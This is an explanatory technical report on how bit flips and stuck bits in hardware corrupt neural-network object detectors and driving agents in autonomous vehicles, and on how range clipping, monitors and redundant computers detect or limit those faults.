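A random flip in a 32-bit number has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting the top exponent bit. If every such flip in a weight corrupted the output and no other flip did, the silent error rate would be 3.1%. Faster R-CNN's rate was 1.5% to 1.8%, so at least about half of its top-bit flips must have caused no silent error. The highest rate, 4.2%, is above 3.1%, so flips in some lower bits must have caused errors too. The researchers found that flips in lower exponent bits could make objects disappear.

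Weight faults caused silent errors about twice as often as activation faults, probably because a convolution applies the same weight at every position in the frame, while an activation affects only part of the next layer. Earlier work on image classifiers, using the Ares fault-injection framework, found a much larger gap, with activations 50 times as resilient as weights.

The table shows how severe the corruption is, which the rates don't measure. The values are averages over the silently corrupted images, with activation faults first and weight faults second.

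| Detector and images | Added ghost boxes | Real objects lost | Image area covered by ghosts | Detected area left empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | 333 / 198 | 42% / 23% | 37% / 40% | 4% / 15% |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | 36 / 59 | 41% / 22% | 63% / 81% | 5% / 3% |
| YOLOv3, Lyft | 174 / 145 | 47% / 21% | 60% / 79% | 5% / 7% |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 33 / 7 | 16% / 4% | 0.7% / 1.5% | 53% / 42% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 0 / 0 | 25% / 10% | 1.7% / 0.3% | 41% / 78% |
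| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0 / 0 | 33% / 30% | 0% / 0% | 40% / 86% |

The number of ghosts is a poor measure of how much of the scene they block. Activation faults in YOLOv3 added nine times as many boxes on COCO as on KITTI, but the KITTI ghosts covered far more of the image because the average box had become 15 times as large. Very few ghosts were detections of real objects with only a wrong label or a slightly shifted box. Most matched no object in the scene, or had both the wrong location and the wrong class.

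Weight faults corrupted more images, but activation faults made the detectors miss a larger share of the real objects in all six combinations. Flips in the worst bit positions eliminated up to about 90% of correct detections.

The last column is low for YOLOv3 partly because ghosts often cover the places where lost objects were, and the calculation treats any covered pixel as occupied. The figures for Faster R-CNN are harder to explain. On KITTI, weight faults removed 30% of the objects but 86% of the detected area. Losing mostly large objects would explain this, but it should also have reduced the average box size, which only fell from about 5,000 to 4,900 pixels. The two averages may cover different sets of images, so the share of objects lost is probably the safer figure to use.

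In a car, Faster R-CNN's failures might be the more worrying, because output that is missing one pedestrian looks normal, while software could easily flag a frame with 300 extra boxes covering most of the road.

### A stuck bit in a video

An error in one frame matters less if the detections in the next are correct, so the researchers tested whether errors would persist. They ran YOLOv3 on a 126-frame Lyft video from a front camera with one bit stuck at 1 throughout, and repeated this for 1,000 faults in activations and 1,000 in weights. They tried only exponent bits, because the earlier tests had found no effect from mantissa bits or from changing a 1 to a 0, and scaled the results to represent faults in all 32 bits.

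They then imitated a simple tracker. For each frame, they merged the ghost boxes into a map of blocked pixels. A pixel counted as persistently blocked if ghosts had covered it in at least 10 of the last 15 frames, which represent a reaction time of half a second at 30 frames per second. If a pixel fell short, the tracker searched within 50 pixels for earlier ghosts, so that a ghost drifting across the image still counted. They applied a similar rule to objects that had disappeared, except that a tracked gap ended as soon as the detector found the object again.

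About 1.8% of activation faults and 3% of weight faults produced a persistent ghost. For ghosts covering more than 15% of the image, the rates were 0.9% and 2.9%, so nearly all the persistent ghosts from weight faults were that large. When the stuck bit was the top exponent bit of a weight, it produced a persistent ghost 96% of the time, and the ghosts covered more than 81% of the image on average. This is consistent with the overall 3% rate for weight faults, since the top exponent bit is one of 32 and 96% of 1/32 is 3%. Persistent misses were much less common, but in the worst cases around 63% of the area of correctly detected objects stayed missing.

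This experiment is also the better guide to an ordinary soft error in a stored weight, because a bit that has flipped from 0 to 1 has the same effect as a bit stuck at 1 until the system reloads the network. A tracker that smooths out single bad frames doesn't protect against either. The ten-frame rule is lenient. Ten frames last a third of a second, and Saxena allowed for only three lost frames, so some shorter disturbances that could matter on the road don't count.

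The result comes from one detector and one video, but Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, report similar evidence about which bits are dangerous. They injected about 112,000 stuck-bit faults into the weights of a small YOLOv3. They called a fault unsafe if it changed the number of detected objects or their labels, or moved the top-ranked box by more than 5%. Every unsafe fault was in an exponent bit. The first layer was the most vulnerable, especially with a cluttered picture of several horses, in which one faulty network detected only a single sheep. The test used only seven images, so it is better evidence of which bits are dangerous than of how often faults would cause detection errors in road scenes.

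### What software injection leaves out

Qutub and colleagues injected faults only into convolution layers because they had found that fully connected layers made little difference. They used 32-bit numbers throughout, and their newest detector dates from 2018. Their error rates are for unprotected memory, since they assumed that a flipped bit reaches the network. Where ECC covers the memory, it would correct all the single flips in stored values. It can also mask a stuck bit, but it could not then correct a second fault in the same word.

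A more basic limitation is that real hardware faults often corrupt a whole block of values instead of a single number, as the neutron-beam tests showed. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) addresses this by simulating permanent faults in the chip's design, keeping those that escape the chip's own protection, and injecting the error patterns they cause. It studies language model training, but detectors also run on GPUs.

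Guerrero Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and Sonza Reorda (2025), in *Effective Fault Effects Evaluation for Permanent Faults in GPUs executing DNNs*, injected faults closer to the hardware. Their tool adds code to the compiled program so that whenever a chosen part of the GPU executes an instruction, one bit of the instruction's input or output is forced to 0 or 1. They tested more than 160,000 permanent faults on ten networks, including three small variants of YOLOv3.

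The consequences depended heavily on which part was faulty. GPUs use integer circuits to calculate memory addresses as well as data, and more than 40% of faults there crashed or hung the program. Faults in predicate registers, which hold the true-or-false results that control a program's path, crashed the YOLO networks more than 95% of the time. Faults in the floating-point circuits never caused a crash, but about 40% of them caused critical silent errors in one YOLOv3 variant. Faults in the tensor cores caused such errors in that variant about 80% of the time, twice the rate for the most vulnerable image classifiers.

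Changing weights in software can't reproduce some of these errors. The first ten or so registers of each GPU thread hold values that determine which part of the data the thread processes. If one has a stuck bit, the thread may do correct arithmetic on the wrong data. Guerrero Balaguera and colleagues found that faults in these registers were by far the most damaging. Faults in the other registers cut accuracy by no more than 15% on average. Within the numbers used in the arithmetic, the exponent was still the most vulnerable part. In the image classifier AlexNet, bits stuck at 1 cut accuracy by up to 68%, with the worst effect in the top exponent bit, while bits stuck at 0 cut it by no more than 9%.

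The harm also depends on how the errors are arranged. In the master's thesis *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, Munir (2026) corrupted the weights of YOLOP, which detects objects, drivable road and lane lines at the same time. Errors along a row, or in a spreading "shattered-glass" pattern, did much more harm than an error at a single point. Lane-line detection degraded most, while the confidence of detected objects fell comparatively little. But Munir mainly added random noise to the weights, which is much milder than a bit flip that turns 0.5 into 10^38.

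There is little evidence on newer detectors. *Global Clipper* (2024) extends the work to transformer-based detectors, mainly to test a way of protecting them. *Hardware Utilization and Inference Performance of Edge Object Detection Under Fault Injection* (2026) covers recent YOLO versions, but the faults it injects are camera images altered with generative models, not bit flips. The networks and the chip work normally, so the results can't show whether newer YOLO versions tolerate a flipped bit any better than YOLOv3.

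### Shorter numbers

Storing numbers in 16 or 8 bits changes how much a flip can change a value. The table shows the worst single flip in a value of 0.5. The 8-bit integer entry is for a network that stores 0.5 as the whole number 50 and multiplies it by a scale of 0.01.

| Format | Bits | 0.5 after the worst flip |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 23 mantissa | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| bfloat16 | 1 sign, 8 exponent, 7 mantissa | 1.7 × 10^38 |
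| float16 | 1 sign, 5 exponent, 10 mantissa | 32,768 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | 8 | −0.78 |

Qutub and colleagues expect their conclusions to apply to bfloat16, because it has the same exponent as a 32-bit float. One bit in 16 is dangerous instead of one in 32, so a given flip is twice as likely to hit it. But the shorter weights should also receive half as many flips, so the number of dangerous hits should stay about the same.

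Measurements on language models support the order in the table. In *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a flip in the top exponent bit of a float16 number cut one model's accuracy on a reading test to 63%, while flips elsewhere left it between 80% and 93%. The study found bfloat16 more vulnerable than float16 because bfloat16 has more exponent bits.

Integers are safer because a flip adds or subtracts a fixed amount, while a flip in a floating-point exponent multiplies the value. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) derives this difference mathematically, and *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), which tested small embedded networks, also concludes that integer scaling stops one flipped weight from dominating a layer's output. However, a whole layer can share one scale, often stored as a floating-point number, and a flip in that scale's exponent would distort every result in the layer. A network has far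 fewer scales than weights, so a random flip will rarely hit one, and extra copies would take very little memory.

An 8-bit format doesn't protect the circuits that do the arithmetic. In *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025) ran 14 image classifiers in 8-bit form on a reconfigurable chip, where memory bits define how the circuits are connected. Flipping one of those bits changes the circuit until the chip is reconfigured. They also injected faults in software into 32-bit versions of the same networks, and tested each fault on 500 images.

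| Fault | No effect on any image | Misclassified images or a hang | Share of faults with any effect that did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip configuration, 8-bit | 86% | 14% | 98% |
| Weight, 32-bit software | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| Activation, 32-bit software | 23% | 19% | 25% |

Buccellato and colleagues conclude that software tests underestimate the impact of faults. That holds only in the last column, which covers only the faults that had some effect. Across all faults, the software tests produced misclassifications more often than the hardware tests. The two kinds of test also used different number formats, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the injection method from that of using 8 bits. It does show that faults in the circuits of an 8-bit system can be severe, since nearly half of the configuration faults that had any effect caused the network to misclassify more than 10% of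 the images.

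## Catching and limiting faults while the detector runs

Most of the dangerous bit flips in the injection tests turned an ordinary number into an enormous one. Software can look for such numbers while the detector runs and catch some faults that ECC and checked matrix multiplication miss. Designers can instead run the whole network on more than one computer and compare the results, or keep a second computer ready to take over.

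Any protection has to be fast. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, put the time available for each camera frame at 33 milliseconds. YOLOv5, a detector released that year, took 25.5 milliseconds per frame. That leaves 7.5 milliseconds, so the protection can add at most 29% to the detector's running time. Running the detector twice on the same chip would take 51 milliseconds, which is too long.

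### A second network as a monitor

In 2018, Schorn, Guntoro and Ascheid published a monitor that is a small neural network. Its inputs are the sums of feature maps, the grids of activations that the filters in a convolution layer produce. The monitor learns which combinations of sums go with a wrong answer. For example, if one map adds up to between 50 and 400 on every normal image and the sum is suddenly 10^12, a weight or activation has probably changed.

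Engineers train the monitor by injecting faults into the main network, recording which ones change its output, and giving the monitor examples of both harmful and harmless faults. This can take a very long time. Chen and colleagues point out that in VGG16, a large image classifier, a fault could corrupt any of more than 30 million values while the network processes a single image.

The developers tested the monitor on two networks, one for road signs. It caught up to 99% of critical errors, up to 97% of its alarms were correct, and it added at most 2.7% to the computation. Chen and colleagues report that the same design covers only 67% of silent errors. They list it as an error corrector, so the lower figure probably counts errors it repaired, not just detected.

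An alarm is useful only if the system can act on it. The system could rerun the frame, or discard it and wait for the next one. Because successive frames are similar, it could also use motion estimation to shift the last good boxes to where the objects should be now. These responses work for a corrupted activation, which is gone by the next frame. But a corrupted weight would cause the same error again, so the system would have to reload the weights.

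*ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) revives the small supervising network, this time to detect errors in the main network's weights. The monitor uses the relations between classes that the main network has learned, and engineers can add it without changing that network. It detected single errors with more than 90% accuracy across five combinations of network and dataset. All five used image classifiers, and the accuracy figure doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms.

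### Limiting activations to their normal range

Chen and colleagues' own method, Ranger, doesn't require training an extra network. Engineers run the fault-free network on about 20% of its training images and record the smallest and largest values in each activation layer. They then add a step after each of these layers that replaces any value above the recorded maximum with the maximum, and any value below the recorded minimum with the minimum. They also apply the same limits to some of the layers that follow, such as max-pooling layers, whose output can't exceed the limit on their inputs unless a fault occurs.

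In an example from the paper, an activation layer with an upper limit of 10 comes first, then a pooling layer, a convolution, and a second activation layer with a limit of 1,000. The pooling layer should output 2, but a fault adds 1,024, so it outputs 1,026. The convolution multiplies by 1, so the wrong value reaches the second activation layer unchanged unless something stops it. The table adds a variant that replaces the value with zero.

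| Protection | Value after the second activation layer | Distance from the correct value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,026 | 1,024 |
| Limits on activation layers only | 1,000 | 998 |
| Limit on the pooling layer too | 10 | 8 |
| Pooling value outside the limit set to zero | 0 | 2 |

Ranger turns a large error into a small one, which the network can usually tolerate, but it doesn't recover the correct value. In six image classifiers, it cut the share of injected faults that caused a silent error from 14.9% to 0.4% on average. In a Comma.ai network that outputs a steering angle, the share fell from 25.0% to 0.5%. In one case, a fault changed the steering angle from 156.6 to −46.5 degrees, and with Ranger the output was 156.9 degrees.

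Ranger helped less with Dave, a steering network from NVIDIA, where the share fell from 20.4% to 7.4%. Dave's last step is an arctangent, which can turn a small error in its input into a large change of angle. A retrained version that outputs degrees instead of radians was more accurate and benefited more from Ranger.

Ranger increased the number of arithmetic operations by only 0.53% on average. The measured running time rose 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds, which still fits easily into the time available. None of the eight networks lost accuracy, and normal values exceeded the limits in only 5 of 50,000 cases with VGG16.

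Tighter limits catch more faults but also cut off more normal values. In the retrained Dave, setting the limits at the 99.9th percentile of recorded values instead of the maximum reduced the rate of silent errors to 2.9%, compared with 22.5% without protection. The average steering error rose only slightly, from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees, but the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight, rose by 41%. Chen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, but it is a poor trade-off for a car, since a few large steering errors are more dangerous than many small ones.

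### What clipping misses

Clipping can't catch a wrong value that stays within the normal range. If the limit is 10, a fault that changes 2 to 9, or 9 to 0, goes undetected. Most such errors are harmless, but Qutub and colleagues found that flips in lower exponent bits could make the detector miss objects.

The last layer is also a problem because its values are the network's output. Chen and colleagues left it out of their fault injection after finding that limits there didn't help. They suggest computing it twice, which would take little extra computation because it holds only 0.0047% of VGG16's values. In a detector, the final layers also output box coordinates, and limits won't catch a box in the wrong part of the image because its coordinates are still within the normal range.

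The tests assumed that ECC or parity protects the memory, and that no faults occur in the chip's control logic because it takes up little of the chip. The neutron-beam results make the second assumption doubtful, because a fault in a GPU's scheduler can corrupt a whole block of values. Ranger reduced silent errors in the classifiers from 47.6% to 0.9% when two to five bits flipped in separate values, but a corrupted block contains far more errors than that.

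Control-logic faults may need a check in the hardware itself. *In-Situ Hardware Error Detection Using Specification-Derived Petri Net Models* (2025) proposes building a Petri net into the chip. A Petri net is a formal model of the steps a process can take and their allowed order. If the accelerator takes a step that the model doesn't allow, the circuit reports an error. Since the model comes from the chip's specification, it should raise no false alarms while the chip works correctly. This check complements clipping, because a chip can follow the correct steps and still compute wrong numbers.

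### Setting the value to zero

Chen and colleagues rejected replacing out-of-range values with zero after it made VGG16 wrong on three of five inputs. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), Geissler, Qutub and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from a much larger test. They compared several kinds of limit on three classifiers, using 500 sets of weight faults, each applied to 1,000 images, and 100,000 sets of activation faults. They flipped only sign and exponent bits, so the error rates are about four times as high as they would be for flips in random positions. The table gives the percentage of images that a single fault caused the network to misclassify.

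| Network | Fault in | No protection | Set to the limit (Ranger) | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | weight | 8.7 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| VGG16 | weight | 11.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AlexNet | weight | 10.9 | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-50 | activation | 4.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| VGG16 | activation | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlexNet | activation | 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Ranger and setting out-of-range values to zero work almost equally well against activation faults, but Ranger is much worse against weight faults. One enormous weight can push most of a feature map out of range, and Ranger then sets all those values to the maximum allowed, as if the feature appeared nearly everywhere in the image. Setting them to zero removes the feature, and the other maps usually contain enough information for the right answer. With ten weight faults at once, VGG16 was wrong on 53.5% of images with Ranger and 0.5% with zeroing.

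Chen and colleagues used only five inputs, too few to outweigh this result. Pattabiraman worked on both papers, so the later one is better read as an update than as a dispute.

Geissler and colleagues wanted the results to support a safety case, a structured argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it. They express the risk from one type of fault as

Risk = P(fault) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))] × severity.

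If a system detects 99% of harmful faults and mitigates 98%, the bracket is 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03. The severity term accounts for cases where a protective measure reduces the number of errors but makes the remaining ones worse.

Any out-of-range value counted as an alarm. This caught at least 98.9% of the faults that led to a silent error. Almost every alarm for weight faults was justified, but 18% of the alarms for activation faults in VGG16 were for faults that didn't change the answer. Normal images raised no alarms in these tests.

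The severity test used ResNet-50 on images from traffic cameras. An error was critical if the network mistook an object for something less vulnerable, such as a pedestrian for a car or for empty background. About 41% of the errors from single weight faults were critical, as were 79% of those from activation faults, which often caused the network to mistake objects for background. Clipping reduced critical errors by at least the same proportion as total errors, and setting values to zero eliminated nearly all critical errors.

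The safety case holds only if the recorded limits suit the images the car will encounter and a fallback handles infinite or invalid values. The evidence also comes from classifiers, which give one answer per image, whereas a detector can get most of an image right and still miss a pedestrian.

### Clipping in transformer detectors

*Global Clipper* (2024) applies range limits to detectors built on transformers. Attention, the central operation of a transformer, can combine values from distant parts of the image, so one corrupted value can spread much further than in a convolution, which combines only nearby values. Limits on activation layers leave most of the attention calculation unprotected. Attention also contains a softmax step, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1, and limiting its output would reduce the network's accuracy when there are no faults.

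The method therefore adds limits to the linear layers inside the attention blocks, which multiply their inputs by weights. It sets any value that is out of range, infinite or NaN to zero. The tests covered two transformers (DINO-DETR and Lite-DETR) and two convolutional detectors (YOLOv3 and SSD) on three image datasets, for about 3.3 million runs in total.

In DINO-DETR, the share of images in which activation faults caused faulty detections fell to almost zero. Weight faults were harder to stop and still affected up to about 3% of images. On the KITTI road images, weight faults reduced the detector's AP50 from 86.9 to 81.6, and Global Clipper restored it. Setting values to zero worked less well in Lite-DETR, which uses a different form of attention. With activation faults, a hybrid that sets values to zero in activation layers but to the nearest limit in linear layers cut faulty detections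 from 4.5% to 0.5%. The best replacement value can therefore differ between networks.

Limiting only two of the four linear layers in each attention block worked about as well as limiting all four. *Global Clipper* describes the overhead as minimal but gives no running times. It also finds that transformers generally resist bit flips better than convolutional detectors, even without protection.

### Hardware fault or bad image

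A monitor that reacts to unusual activations may also react to unusual images. The cause matters because rerunning the network can fix a brief hardware fault, while a blurred frame gives the same result every time. In that case, the car would have to rely more on other sensors or slow down.

In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) found that a bit flip in memory typically makes a few activations enormous, while noise, blur or low contrast shifts many activations slightly.

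Their monitor adds up each feature map in a layer, as Schorn's does, but then keeps only the minimum, the maximum and every tenth percentile of the sums. It compares these 11 numbers with their ranges in fault-free runs. A decision tree, a series of threshold tests that an engineer can read, then classifies the frame as normal or as affected by noise, blur, low contrast or a memory fault.

The full version for YOLOv3 uses 825 numbers from 75 layers, but two numbers from two layers work almost as well. One of the two layers usually has to be near the end of the network, because a fault after the last monitored layer would go unnoticed. The other is in the first half and helps distinguish bad images from memory faults.

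Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the full monitor caught at least 98% of silent errors, and at least 96% of its alarms were correct. When it also had to tell memory faults from image problems, precision and recall were still about 95% or higher. Recall was lowest for memory faults, falling as low as 90.6% in one detector, and the most common mistake was falsely reporting noise. The reduced monitor added only 0.3% to 1.6% to the running time of the object detectors and was more than 10% faster than Schorn's method. It added 54% to the running time of AlexNet, a small classifier.

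So a monitor can distinguish a hardware fault from a bad image, at least for the three kinds of image problem in its training data. The tests didn't include snow, unfamiliar objects, deliberate attacks, or hardware faults outside the convolution layers.

The precision figures also need care, because about two-thirds of the test data were faulty, while nearly every frame on the road is free of hardware faults. The paper reports that the monitor correctly rules out a given fault type 99.6% to 99.8% of the time. If 0.2% of normal frames caused a false alarm, a camera running at 30 frames per second would produce 216 false alarms an hour. At a raw rate of 20,000 FIT, a real upset would occur about once in 50,000 hours. Almost every alarm would be false, so the response has to be minor, such as rerunning the frame, rather than an emergency stop. The 97% precision of Schorn's monitor has the same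 limitation.

### Copies of the whole computer

In triple modular redundancy, three computers run the same network on the same frame and a voter takes the majority answer. It should raise almost no false alarms, because identical computers that do the same arithmetic in the same order should give identical answers. Chen and colleagues compare its cost with that of other methods, using results from several studies:

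| Method | Silent errors covered | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies with a vote | 100% | 200% |
| Duplicating only the most vulnerable computations | about 60% | 30% |
| Detecting unusually large activations and rerunning | 99.5% | 74% |
| Schorn's monitor, used as a corrector | 67% | 0.95% |
| Ranger | 97% | 0.53% |

The third method also has a false-positive rate of over 30%. The 100% for triple redundancy holds only if no more than one computer fails at a time and the voter works. The two extra computers add to the car's price and power use, so researchers look for cheaper methods.

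A primary computer with a backup needs only one extra computer. Saxena models a pair in which each computer fails at a rate λ. The system detects a share c of the primary's failures and switches to the backup. If a failure of the primary goes undetected, the whole system fails at once, because the car acts on a wrong answer. If the backup fails first, the primary carries on alone. The chance that the system has failed by time t is

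F(t) = 1 − (1 + c)e^(−λt) + c·e^(−2λt).

With perfect detection, a pair of computers has an average time to failure of 1.5/λ, compared with 1/λ for one computer. While both are working, a failure is twice as likely as with one, so the first failure comes after 1/(2λ) on average. The remaining computer then lasts another 1/λ on average. Doubling the hardware therefore increases the average time to failure by only 50%, which seems a small gain.

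But a car drives for only hours at a time, and engineers can repair it between drives. On a short drive with perfect detection, the system fails only if both computers fail, and the chance of that is about (λt)². With imperfect detection, the chance that the system fails is about (1 − c)λt. The table uses Saxena's failure rate of 200 FIT per computer and a 10-hour drive.

| System | Average time to failure | Chance of failure in 10 hours | Failure rate during the drive |
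|---|---|---|---|
| One computer | 5.0 million hours | 1 in 500,000 | 200 FIT |
| Backup, 90% detected | 7.25 million hours | 1 in 5 million | 20 FIT |
| Backup, 97% detected | 7.43 million hours | 1 in 17 million | 6 FIT |
| Backup, 99% detected | 7.48 million hours | 1 in 50 million | 2 FIT |
| Backup, 100% detected | 7.5 million hours | 1 in 250 billion | 0.0004 FIT |

Raising detection from 90% to 100% hardly changes the average time to failure, but it cuts the chance of failure on the drive by a factor of 50,000. How much a backup helps therefore depends on the system that decides when to use it. Here, at least 95% detection would be necessary to get below the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT. A monitor that catches 98% of silent errors would be good enough in theory, if every alarm led to a successful switch within 100 milliseconds. It would not be good enough if false alarms were frequent, because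 each one would take a healthy computer out of service.

A single computer has to recover within the same 100 milliseconds, but with a backup, according to Saxena, repair can wait until the driver next switches off the car.

All these figures assume independent failures. If both computers run the same network, both will miss the same type of cyclist that was badly labelled in the training data, and a bug in shared software can stop both at once. Saxena recommends computers of different design for this reason. Their outputs will then differ slightly even when both work, so the comparison has to allow for small shifts in a box, which makes it harder to tell a fault from a normal difference.

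### Who guards the monitor

The protective software runs on hardware that can fail too. If a bit flip makes one of Ranger's limits enormous, that layer loses its protection and nothing else changes. This is a latent fault under ISO 26262. If the flip makes the limit tiny, Ranger will cut off normal values in every frame. Each layer has only a few limits, so a system could store several copies and compare them.

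Monitors that add up activations can also fail when a huge error in the activations makes the sum overflow. In the 2023 tests, Geissler and colleagues found infinite or invalid values in the monitor's calculations at rates of 0.2% to 5.1%. These values are easy to detect, so the system loses a frame but shouldn't be misled.

Saxena also proposes a separate checker for the two computers. The system's failure rate then depends very little on how well each computer detects its own faults, but the checker has to be reliable. He recommends structural tests of the hardware whenever the driver switches the car on or off, and periodic tests during the drive that finish within the time the car can tolerate a fault. Engineers could also test a monitor at start-up by feeding it recorded faulty activations and confirming that it raises an alarm.

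## From a faulty network to a crash in simulation

A wrong detection is dangerous only if the car steers, accelerates or brakes wrongly because of it, and only if something is in the way. A detector's error rates can't show how often that happens, so researchers connect the driving software to a simulator. The simulator sends camera images to the software and moves a simulated car according to the software's commands. Each image depends on what the car has just done, so an error can grow from frame to frame, or the software can correct it.

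### Two driving agents with a corrupted weight

In *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues (2024) tested two driving systems in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Learning by Cheating (LBC) is a research agent that drives without human help. Its network takes a front-camera image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and outputs five points for the car to drive through. A simple controller then sets the steering, throttle and brakes. OpenPilot is a driver-assistance system for more than 250 car models, and a human driver has to supervise it. Its network outputs lane lines, road edges and the vehicles ahead, among other things.

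LBC's network has 21 million weights of 32 bits each. That makes 680 million possible single flips and about 10.5 billion possible pairs of flips within one weight. (The paper gives 21 billion because it counts each pair twice.) Random tests will rarely hit the worst of them, so the researchers ranked the weights with a modified Taylor criterion, which comes from work on removing unneeded weights from networks:

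importance = (g × w)²

Here w is the weight and g is the gradient, the rate at which the network's error changes as the weight changes. Setting the weight to zero would change the error by roughly g × w. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.2 scores 0.01. A weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 2 scores 0.0004, because removing such a small weight changes little. The researchers calculated the gradients from real driving footage, and the highest-ranked weights were mostly in the early layers. The formula is only a rough guide to how bit flips affect the network, because it estimates the effect of small changes and a flip can make a weight enormous.

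For the main tests, they flipped two bits in one weight and used the corrupted network for a whole drive on a curved road in cloudy weather. ECC would normally detect a double flip and stop the program, so the results apply best to a computer without ECC, or to one that keeps running after ECC detects the error.

In the table, a lane invasion means the car wrongly crossed a lane line, even slightly. A hazard means the car followed another car too closely or left its lane by more than a set distance.

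| Agent and faulty weights | Lane invasion | Hazard | Collision | Driver had to take over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBC, none | 1% | 0% | 0% | no driver |
| LBC, random | 6% | 5.9% | 5.9% | no driver |
| LBC, top 500 | 12% | 12% | 12% | no driver |
| LBC, top 50 | 14% | 14% | 14% | no driver |
| OpenPilot, none | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenPilot, random | 23.4% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
| OpenPilot, top 500 | 29.6% | 10.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% |
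| OpenPilot, top 50 | 62.5% | 22.7% | 0.5% | 18.3% |

Every hazard in LBC ended in a collision, and the hazards typically began within two seconds. The 5.9% for random faults is close to the 6.25% chance that one of two flips hits the top exponent bit. Flips in that bit also caused most of the false boxes in the detector tests. The paper doesn't single out that bit, but it reports that single flips in the exponent caused the most hazards and flips in the mantissa the fewest. If 5.9% held for all driving, uncorrected faults of this kind would have to stay below about 170 FIT to meet the ASIL D limit of 10 FIT.

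OpenPilot had far fewer collisions than LBC. With faults in the top 50 weights, it got into hazardous situations more often than LBC, but it rarely crashed because it could return control to a driver, which the study counts as successful mitigation. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) points out that real drivers who supervise automation often react late and lose concentration. *Pitfalls of Deep Neural Networks in Automotive Environments* (2023), an earlier version of the study, concludes that the fully autonomous agent is more susceptible to faults than the driver-assistance system. That conclusion seems too simple, because the comparison shows the value of an attentive driver at least as much as any difference between the networks.

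### Which protections worked

OpenPilot's most common alert meant that its planner couldn't find a feasible path. It appeared in 19.8% of runs with random faults but only 4.0% of runs with faults in the top 50 weights, even though those faults caused many more hazards. This is probably because the check catches impossible outputs but misses feasible paths that are wrong.

Schmedding and colleagues equipped LBC with Ranger, which limits activations to their normal range. They tested it on a curved road, a straight road and a turn at an intersection, in cloudy, rainy, wet and sunset conditions. Ranger reduced the effects of faults in every case, with significant improvements in cloudy weather, the condition in which they had recorded the activation limits.

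Ranger's benefit also depended on where the fault was. In four corrupted networks examined more closely, faults in layers 10 and 30 caused a collision in every run without Ranger and in none with it. Ranger barely helped with faults near the end of the network. A fault in layer 37 still caused a collision in every run, and Ranger lowered the collision rate for a fault in layer 38 only from 84.7% to 78.4%.

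Some faults matter only during a particular manoeuvre. LBC has a separate final branch for each command, and a fault in the left-turn branch has no effect until the car has to turn left. In one such case, only one of the five points was wrong, but the car took the corner too wide and hit a wall. Schmedding and colleagues call rain a challenging condition, but they don't conclude that rain or sharp turns make faults more dangerous. Other studies have clearer evidence on both.

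### Choosing the fault and the moment

*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, by Jha and colleagues, looks for dangerous moments as well as dangerous faults. The researchers define a safety margin:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

The safety margin is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, minus the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if the margin is positive without it and zero or negative with it. In one example, a car is travelling at 33.5 metres per second when another vehicle cuts in and reduces the margin from 20 metres to 2. A fault then raises the throttle from 0.2 to 0.6, and the car crashes. If the margin had still been 20 metres, the same fault might have done no harm.

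The researchers listed 41 kinds of wrong output, such as full throttle or a deleted obstacle. With 2,400 frames in a scenario, that gives 98,400 possible faults, which would take 615 days to simulate, so they instead trained a Bayesian network, a model of how variables such as detected objects, planned commands and speed affect one another. For each frame, they set one variable to a faulty value, used the model to predict the car's motion one step later, and recalculated the margin.

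In under four hours, this method selected 561 critical faults across three urban scenarios in which Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, drove the car. Simulating these faults took another 54 hours and confirmed that 460 caused hazards, 95% of which were accidents involving a pedestrian. All 460 occurred in 68 of the 7,200 frames. About 5,000 faults injected at random over several weeks caused no hazards.

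The contrast is partly due to the different types of fault tested. If 460 of the 295,200 possible faults in the three scenarios are dangerous, 5,000 random picks from that list should include about eight. But the random tests also included bit flips in GPU instructions, which usually do less harm than sudden full throttle. The selected faults show where a wrong output would be dangerous, but they don't measure how often hardware would produce one. Jha and colleagues simulated only the faults their method selected, so the number of dangerous faults it missed is unknown.

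Many of the critical moments came when the software first registered a pedestrian or when the car began to brake. Others came in turns with no vehicle ahead, where a missing lane or a wrong steering value was enough to cause a hazard. On other stretches, the car could follow the vehicle in front if the lane markings disappeared from its data.

### How driving software absorbs errors

In a separate test, Jha and colleagues injected 2,400 bit flips into the GPU calculations of DriveAV, NVIDIA's driving system. Only 1.9% changed a steering, throttle or brake command without making the software crash or hang, and none caused a hazard.

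Several parts of the software can reduce the effect of an error. Sensor fusion lets the camera and lidar compensate for each other's mistakes. The faults selected by the Bayesian method never included a wrong object class from the camera alone, but a wrong class after fusion accounted for 15% of the critical faults. Tracking fills in frames where the detector misses an object, and a controller smooths sudden changes in the commands.

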